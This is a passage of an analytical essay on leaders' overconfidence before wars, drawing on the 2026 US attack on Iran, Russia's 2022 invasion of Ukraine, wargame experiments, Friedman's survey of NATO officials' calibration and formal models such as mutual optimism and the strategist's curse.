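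Hew Strachan had warned against this kind of confidence two years earlier, in his foreword to Cohen and O'Brien's study of the Ukraine forecasts. He expected AI's ability to interpret large amounts of data to encourage hopes that intelligence would come to direct operations. In the 1990s, he recalled, American strategists had assumed that an army with a nearly complete picture of the battlefield could dictate the pace and outcome of a war. But superior information did little to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 or to end the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan satisfactorily. It had made possible "stunning individual successes", he wrote, but had not by itself brought victory. The killing of Khamenei and his colleagues on the first morning fits this description closely.

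Speed also multiplies mistakes. If one target in a hundred is wrong, a force makes one such mistake a day when it strikes 100 targets and ten when it strikes 1,000. On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek wrote that press reports citing American officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (Outlook India, September 2026). If the cause was an old record of what the building was, a faster system would have led to the strike sooner without correcting the error.

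Contrary to the principle of convergence, the fighting did not bring the two governments' expectations together, because it tested two different kinds of strength. The United States showed that it could destroy almost any fixed target in Iran by bombing, but Iran showed that it could still disrupt the world's oil trade by closing the strait, so each government had evidence that it was winning the contest it cared about.

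They also had a commitment problem. Trump had withdrawn from the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018, although Iran was complying with it, and the February 2026 attack came during new negotiations. Iranian leaders therefore have good reason to doubt that concessions would protect them. American leaders, in turn, saw Iran attack merchant ships three weeks after it signed the June agreement.

Ammunition stocks indicate how long the Pentagon was ready to fight. On 5 March Hegseth said that American munitions were "full up". By July, according to CSIS figures, American forces had fired about 65% of the 2,330 Patriot interceptors they had at the start of the war. At that average rate, the rest would have lasted less than three months. Trump reportedly called off a major attack because of the shortage. In 1980 Iraq likewise had only enough shells for a short war.

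### Trump and Putin compared

McIntyre (2026), in *Trump and Putin are learning parallel lessons about modern warfare*, a July article in the Washington Examiner, argued that Trump and Putin had both started wars of choice and had not won the quick and total victories they expected. Both hoped that removing the enemy's leaders would decide the war, and both counted on the population to turn against its government or at least accept the change. Trump called the war "a short excursion" and said that to him Iran was "just a military operation", much as Putin had avoided the word "war".

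But the two wars differ in ways that matter for the forecasts. Russia invaded with a ground army, which was stuck on the roads to Kyiv when the plan failed. The United States and Israel attacked Iran mainly from the air. Trump could halt the bombing after 39 days without withdrawing an army or giving up territory, while Putin has annexed land that he would have to surrender or defend. An air campaign is easier to stop, and because it puts far fewer of the attacker's own people at risk, it is also easier to start and resume.

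Russia meant to occupy and annex Ukraine, but the United States had no such plan for Iran. Hegseth promised that the operation would be the opposite of the endless war in Iraq, so the administration had learned from that war to avoid an occupation. This did not make its hope of changing Iran's government more realistic, because changing a government is harder without an army in the capital. Netanyahu said on 19 March, "You can't make a revolution from the air," and spoke of the need for a ground component.

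Trump answers to a legislature, courts and voters, which is the strongest objection to the comparison, but these checks did little to prevent the war. He began it without Congress's approval, and in May the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, cancelled a vote on ending it. The free flow of information did not stop him either, since the intelligence council had told him before the attack that the regime would probably survive. Newspapers reported that warning within days of the first strikes, whereas the warnings to Saddam stayed secret until after his fall.

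Voters had more influence later. On 8 October Trump said that the military would not resume strikes before the congressional elections of 3 November, but the first raid on Qeshm came the day before the vote. His party lost both houses of Congress, and poll respondents named the war and the economy among the main reasons. Putin faced no comparable risk from Russian elections.

Trump's administration also had some of the habits that keep bad news from a dictator. In August *The Washington Post* reported that he felt misled about the missile shortage, which he denied, and he threatened long prison sentences for people who leaked information about military supplies. The administration also gave lie-detector tests to about fifty members of the Joint Chiefs' staff.

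The war shows that a leader can expect too much from a quick attack even when his advisers are not afraid of him and the press is free. American intelligence officers gave Trump an accurate but unwelcome forecast, the kind the FSB apparently never gave Putin, and Trump attacked a week later. One war is not enough evidence to tell whether elected leaders make such errors less often than dictators.

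## What experiments, statistics and formal models say about overconfidence before wars

Historians mostly study expectations of a short war in cases where the war went badly. Those cases cannot show how common overconfidence is or whether it makes people more likely to fight. To find out, researchers need many decisions made under comparable conditions, including decisions not to fight.

### Wargames and imaginary crises

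Dominic Johnson argues that leaders systematically overrate their own power. In 2006 he and several colleagues published an experiment in which volunteers played political leaders in a dispute. Men overrated their chances of success, but women did not. The more players overrated themselves, the more likely they were to attack. All the players faced the same game, so differences in their situations cannot explain who attacked. But the experimenters did not randomly assign overconfidence, so competitiveness may have led some players both to expect to win and to attack.

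Some players may also have attacked because they wanted to win the game, so the follow-up study had no opponent. For *Dead Certain* (2012), Johnson, McDermott and colleagues gave 130 men, mostly students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, written accounts of three crises: a hijacked airliner, a Taliban resurgence in Afghanistan, and a possible coup against a socialist leader in Latin America. Answering as president of the United States, each man chose between a concession, negotiation and an attack, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely his choice was to succeed. In the Latin American case, he could let the leader nationalise American property, negotiate compensation, or send special forces and the CIA to help with the coup.

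The more confident men chose more aggressive policies, as did conservatives and men who favoured using force in Iraq and Iran. But nobody can know whether an imaginary raid would have worked, so the study measured confidence rather than overconfidence, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. Each man also rated his confidence in the policy he had already picked, so some may have favoured an attack first and then persuaded themselves that it would succeed.

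Findings from students may not apply to heads of government, but there is older evidence about officials. In the 1970s the political scientist Lloyd Etheredge asked senior members of the US State Department for their views on 49 crises between 1898 and 1968. Officials who dominated their subordinates and families were more likely to favour threatening or using force. He could predict their preferences from this trait with more than 75% accuracy. This shows that personality affects professionals' views on force, but dominance is not the same as overrating one's chances.

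### Why overconfidence might have evolved

Johnson thinks that humans overrate themselves because doing so once gave them an evolutionary advantage. Johnson and Fowler's *The evolution of overconfidence* (2011) presents a mathematical model in which two individuals want the same resource, and each claims it if he thinks he is the stronger. If only one claims it, he gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, both suffer losses, and the stronger one wins the resource. An overconfident individual loses some fights but also takes resources that a more cautious rival leaves alone. Overconfidence spreads through the population if the resource is valuable enough compared with the losses from fighting.

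Suppose the resource is worth 10 and each side loses 3 if they fight. Someone with a 40% chance of winning gains 1 on average (40% of 10, minus 3) by claiming it, even if his rival is certain to fight. If he claims only when he thinks he is stronger, he will do better by overrating his strength and claiming the resource than by judging his strength accurately and staying out, which gets him nothing.

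The accurate individual does worse only because he follows a poor rule. If he weighed his 40% chance of winning, the prize and the likely losses from a fight, he would claim the resource too, without overestimating his strength. The model may therefore explain why people evolved overconfidence as a substitute for calculation, but it does not show that overconfidence helps a general staff, which can calculate.

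The 2011 simulation *Fortune Favours the Bold* has the same weakness, because part of the overconfident states' advantage depends on a rule that was too cautious for accurate states. States with different levels of confidence competed, and the overconfident ones came to predominate. They attacked more often, gained more resources, and joined in attacks on weak states, which had to divide their defences. When the rules required overwhelming superiority before attacking, accurate states also missed wars they would probably have won.

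Johnson claims that overconfidence was useful in the past, not that it still is. In a small fight, a confident man could rally his friends and frighten an enemy who could see him. A modern leader commands a mass army from far away, and his enemies may not notice how confident he is. This would explain why the bias survives although it now does harm. But a tendency that most people share cannot by itself explain why Putin launched a full invasion in 2022 and not in 2014. Explaining the timing also requires political factors, such as the years Putin had spent replacing independent advisers with loyal ones.

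### How sure national security officials are

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) is the largest study of overconfidence among people who work on security. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, surveyed 1,894 officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners who were attending advanced courses at military colleges run by Canada, Norway, the United States and NATO. In most groups more than 90% took part, so the results do not reflect only the officials most interested in such a survey.

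Each official estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true. Most concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Some were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Friedman then measured calibration, or how well the stated chances matched the results. Statements that well-calibrated officials call 90% likely turn out to be true nine times in ten.

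| What officials said about a statement | How often it was true |
|---|---|
| 90% likely | 57% |
| 10% likely | 32% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |

When officials were completely sure that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were more overconfident about forecasts than about facts, though the forecasting questions may have been harder.

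Friedman also gave each person a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth, so lower is better. An official who calls a statement 90% likely scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. If such statements are true 57% of the time, his average is about 0.35. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% did worse than 0.25. Their estimates were informative, since they gave higher chances to statements that were more often true, but 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less sure of every answer.

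This kind of error can ruin a plan that depends on several assumptions, as the Russian plan of 2022 depended on four. If planners think each of the four is 90% likely and independent of the others, they will put the chance that all hold at 66%. If each is really 57% likely, the chance is about 11%. No Russian officials took part in the study, and Friedman says it cannot show whether officials in countries such as China make the same errors. But the bias appeared in all nineteen groups he surveyed, among soldiers and civilians alike.

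In another test, Friedman gave different officials opposite versions of the same question. For example, some estimated the chance that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average estimates should add up to 100%, but over 280 such questions they added up to 110%. People seem to find it easier to imagine why a statement might be true than why it might be false.

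Friedman suggests that this tendency contributes to mutual optimism, because each government asks whether its own side will win. In the earlier example, where a month of war costs each side 0.01, an excess of ten percentage points would prevent a deal only if both sides expected less than five months of fighting. The bias is therefore dangerous mainly to governments that also expect a short war. But the officials in the study had no stake in the answers, and people judging their own army may be more biased.

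Some randomly chosen officials first spent an average of two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. They scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). Almost all the improvement (91%) came from being less sure, so the text did little to help them tell true statements from false ones. On average, they still did worse than someone who always answered 50%. Each person took the survey only once, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

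These were quick answers to a survey, and officials may do better when they have time and colleagues to check their work. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were too cautious. Another study found that American estimates of nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first but improved. Formal analysis may remove much of the bias, but leaders do not always rely on it. Senior members of George W. Bush's administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq and assumed that stabilising the country would be easy.

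### False optimism in crises that did not lead to war

These findings fit Stephen Van Evera's claim that some false optimism preceded every major war since 1740. Johnson adds in his RSIS commentary that defenders can be falsely optimistic too. In the Second World War, for example, the British, French and Soviet governments underestimated Germany's strength, Germany underestimated Britain and the Soviet Union, and Japan underestimated the United States.

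But the claim holds if just one government is somewhat too optimistic. If five powers are involved in a crisis and each has an independent 50% chance of overrating itself, at least one will do so in about 97% of crises. Historians also know who lost, so a leader who accurately estimated his chances at 60% and then lost can easily look overconfident, especially when his hopeful speeches survive in the archives.

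The claim also covers only wars. Suppose researchers had checked 200 serious crises for false optimism, and 20 of those crises had led to war.

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| At least one side too optimistic | 20 | 90 |
| Neither side too optimistic | 0 | 90 |

In this example, 18% of the crises with false optimism led to war and none of the others did, so optimism would matter a great deal. But if at least one side had also been too optimistic in all 180 peaceful crises, the chance of war with false optimism would be 10%, the same as for crises overall. Van Evera's finding would be the same in both cases because it concerns only the wars.

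Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub avoided some of these difficulties by studying secret alliances in a 2016 article, which Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* summarises. If a state has an ally that its opponent does not know about, the opponent will underestimate that state, and researchers can establish this without knowing how the crisis ended. Bas and Schub concluded that the resulting mutual optimism was a significant cause of conflict.

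The finding supports Fearon's explanation more than Johnson's, because a government that does not know about a secret treaty has a good reason to be wrong, while Johnson's leaders misjudge facts they could have known. Secret treaties were also much more common before the First World War than they are now. The study is therefore good evidence that hidden strength causes wars, but it helps little in judging a government that ignored published warnings.

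### How well statistics predict a war's length

Most of this research concerns who will win. The main statistical work on how long wars last is by Bennett and Stam, who found in 1996 that strategy, terrain and capabilities mattered more than the type of government. In *Revisiting predictions of war duration* (2009), they corrected errors in the accuracy figures they had first reported. Researchers had no agreed way to measure how well such a model fits, so Bennett and Stam compared its errors with those of a naive forecast. If the naive forecast missed by 300 days on average and the model by 240, for example, the model would have cut the error by 20%. Their model still did significantly better than the naive forecast.

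Beating a naive forecast of something as variable as war is a modest achievement. A statistical model also usually fits the wars its builders used better than it predicts the next one. And because a planner has to supply the inputs, the model cannot correct his misjudgment of how both sides will fight. Russian planners in 2022 would have entered a strategy of rapid movement against an army they expected to collapse, but the war became one of attrition, fighting that aims to exhaust the enemy's men and materiel.

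Simple averages don't need these inputs. Someone who knew only how long past wars between states had lasted would have thought a ten-day war very unlikely, and would not have sent columns towards Kyiv with food and fuel for only three or four days.

Psychologists call the failure to use such averages the planning fallacy. People estimate how long a task will take by imagining its steps, and pay too little attention to how long similar tasks have taken. Rose McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, lists the planning fallacy and overconfidence among four biases that are particularly dangerous in the personalist rulers of new nuclear powers. A third is the illusion of validity, or too much trust in a judgement because the evidence for it makes a coherent story. She argues that such rulers are freer to act on their biases because institutions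 and public opinion restrain them less.

The planning fallacy explains how a planner can be right about who will win and still expect too short a war, so it fits errors about the length of wars better than overconfidence about victory does. Russia's ten-day plan of 2022 and the Soviet timetable for crossing Finland both look like examples, since each listed the attacker's movements day by day and left little room for the enemy's. But a planner may also write a short timetable because his ruler wants one or because his army cannot support a longer war, so the timetables alone cannot show that the planning fallacy was the cause.

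### Should two confident governments learn from each other?

Mutual optimism raises a logical problem if leaders are rational, because a government that sees its enemy prepare to fight should wonder what the enemy knows. Fey and Ramsay (2007) used a dice game in *Mutual Optimism and War* to show where this reasoning leads.

Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own number. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, nothing happens. Alice would like to play with a 4, because it beats three of Bob's numbers and loses to only two. But Bob will also play only with a 4, 5 or 6, so if he agrees, her 4 can at best tie. She should refuse with a 4, and so should he. Each then knows that the other will play only with a 5 or 6, so a 5 can at best tie too, and both should refuse with it. That leaves only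 the 6s, which tie, so both players would lose the fee. So neither plays, whatever they roll.

Fey and Ramsay proved the same result for a class of models of war. Two rational governments that know war is wasteful will not both choose it out of optimism, because each should infer from the other's confidence that it has overrated its own chances. They extended the result to leaders who ignore some of the information they receive.

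Their proof assumes that war happens only if both sides choose it, and that each side can always choose a peaceful settlement instead. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, objected that the second assumption lets a government impose peace on an enemy that would rather fight. Ukraine could not stop an invasion the way Alice can stop the game, by refusing to take part.

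In the model that Slantchev and Tarar prefer, one government makes an offer without knowing whether its opponent is strong or weak. A generous offer avoids war because both kinds of opponent will accept it, but it gives a weak one more than necessary. A harsh offer gets better terms from a weak opponent but leads to war with a strong one. The government therefore makes the harsh offer if it is confident enough that the opponent is weak. In this model, war happens only when that government is optimistic and its opponent is strong, which gives the opponent reason to be optimistic too.

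The model also shows why the expected length of a war matters. Suppose Russia makes the offer, and Ukraine has a 50% chance of winning if it is strong and 20% if it is weak. Control of Ukraine is again worth 1, and each side loses 0.01 for each month of war. Compared with a generous offer, a harsh demand gains Russia 0.3 if Ukraine is weak. If Ukraine is strong, the harsh demand leaves Russia worse off by 0.02 for each month of war, because a generous offer would have avoided both sides' losses and let Russia keep the amount saved.

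| War Russia expects | Loss if Ukraine is strong | Russia should moderate its demand if it thinks Ukraine is strong with a chance above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.02 | 94% |
| 15 months | 0.30 | 50% |

A government that expects a one-month war should therefore make harsh demands even if it thinks its opponent is probably strong, because it expects to lose almost nothing if the opponent rejects them. Slantchev and Tarar did not apply their model to Ukraine, and Russia gave Ukraine no clear final offer before it attacked in 2022. But a demand for surrender can be a rational gamble for a government whose only mistake is underestimating the length of the war.

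Fey and Ramsay replied in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), where they dropped the condition that both sides must agree to war. They objected that only one side has private information in Slantchev and Tarar's model, so the model cannot be about mutual optimism. They showed that if the other side also has even a little private information, war can break out when only one side is optimistic, and two optimistic sides sometimes settle.

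They compare the problem to an office that two students share. The light is on whenever at least one of them is there, but someone who sees it on when both are in might conclude that it takes two people to turn it on. Similarly, war may often occur when both sides are optimistic, although one side's optimism is enough to make it possible.

Their models even allow for war when neither side is optimistic. A government can reason that its decision to attack matters only if the enemy is not going to attack anyway. An enemy that holds back is more likely to be weak, so the government may attack even if its own information is discouraging. Ukraine did not mobilise before the invasion, largely to protect its economy. A Russian planner could easily have read this as weakness, though nobody has shown that one did.

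The two pairs of researchers partly disagree about what "mutual optimism" means, but they agree that private information can lead rational governments to war. Fey and Ramsay's later work is more useful for understanding a surprise attack, because the attacker does not need the defender's agreement. It matches the earlier example, in which Russia's expectation of a short war was enough on its own to prevent a deal.

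Real leaders may not draw Alice's conclusion. Slantchev and Tarar point out that someone who thinks his enemy cannot see the truth will learn nothing from the enemy's readiness to fight. If Putin believed his own claim that Kyiv had silenced millions of opponents, he could see Ukrainian defiance as the stubbornness of a few politicians, without doubting his estimate.

### The strategist's curse

A leader may also be too optimistic because of how he chooses a plan. A government that compares several war plans will tend to choose one whose chances it has overestimated, even if its estimates are right on average. The political scientist Dan Altman calls this the "strategist's curse". It resembles the winner's curse in economics, in which the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who has most overestimated the value of what is for sale.

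Suppose every plan has a 50% chance of success. The general staff makes mistakes, but not in any particular direction, so its estimate for each plan is equally likely to be 30%, 50% or 70%. The leader chooses the plan with the highest estimate.

| Plans considered | Average estimate for the chosen plan | Chance that at least one plan gets 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 63% | 70% |
| 10 | 70% | 98% |

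The real chance of success is 50% in every row. If the leader will fight only when a plan appears to have a 70% chance, he will attack a third of the time with one plan to choose from and almost always with ten. Considering more plans makes him more likely to start a war he would reject if he knew the real odds. *Optimizer's curse*, an EA Forum encyclopaedia entry on decision-making, describes the general problem. If three options are all worth nothing, the one that looks best will on average appear to be worth something.

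The same problem affects estimates of a war's length. If three plans would each take twelve months, and the staff is equally likely to estimate six, twelve or eighteen months for each, the estimate for the plan that looks fastest will average eight months.

The curse could also produce Van Evera's pattern without any psychological bias. Suppose many leaders each have a plan with a 50% chance of success, and their staffs' estimates of that chance vary randomly but are correct on average. If only the leaders whose staffs estimate 70% go to war, every one of them is too optimistic by twenty points. The leaders who were too pessimistic stay at peace, and historians of war never study them. Johnson's bias may exist too, but a list of optimistic attackers does not prove it.

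A fairly easy remedy is for a leader who has chosen a plan to ask people who took no part in the choice to estimate its chances again. In the example, their estimates would average 50%, because they would not repeat the first staff's lucky errors. This works only if the second group is independent and has the relevant facts. In 2022 Russia kept its plan so secret that it is hard to see who could have made the second estimate.

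Of the earlier cases, the Soviet attack on Finland comes closest to fitting the curse. Stalin could choose between Shaposhnikov's slow, concentrated attack and Meretskov's attack along the whole border, and he preferred the one that was supposed to win quickly. But he already believed that the Finns would hardly fight, so random errors in the estimates were not the whole reason for his choice. The curse explains how even a careful planner can go wrong, but it is less necessary as an explanation when a ruler already favours the most hopeful plan.

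### What fits the invasion of Ukraine

The research on Ukraine gives more support to the view that Russia handled information badly than to the view that Ukraine's strength was hidden. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (2023) examined why many experts thought Russia would not invade. They had reasoned that an invasion would do Russia too much harm. The article argues that they did not allow enough for a regime that was taking more and more risks and was bad at processing information about Ukrainian and Western views. The evidence that Russian leaders already had, such as the FSB's surveys and the published warnings, also suggests that they handled information badly. But Ukraine had some hidden strengths, including the air defences and aircraft that it dispersed in the last hours before the invasion.

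European governments made a different mistake. *Blinded by Bias* (2025), a chapter from HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, describes French and German scepticism about American warnings of an invasion. A senior French officer recalled that his colleagues thought the Americans were lying to push them into something aggressive. Friedman's broader finding about excessive certainty fits this case better than his finding that officials too readily accept statements as true, since the French rejected a true one. Excessive certainty also includes being too sure that something will not happen.

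Excessive certainty is the mechanism with the strongest evidence, drawn from tens of thousands of judgements by people who do this kind of work. But those judgements were survey answers, and nobody has tested heads of government in the same way. Wargame experiments link overconfidence with attacking, but the evidence is much smaller in scale. The case for one-sided optimism rests on models that fit a surprise attack better than models in which both sides have to choose war. The evolutionary theory is the hardest to test against any particular war.

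The strategist's curse arises mathematically whenever estimates contain errors and leaders pick the plan that looks best, but its size in real governments is unknown. To measure it, historians would need the plans a government rejected as well as the one it used, and a record of what the staff thought of each at the time. The captured Russian orders contain only the plan that Russia carried out.
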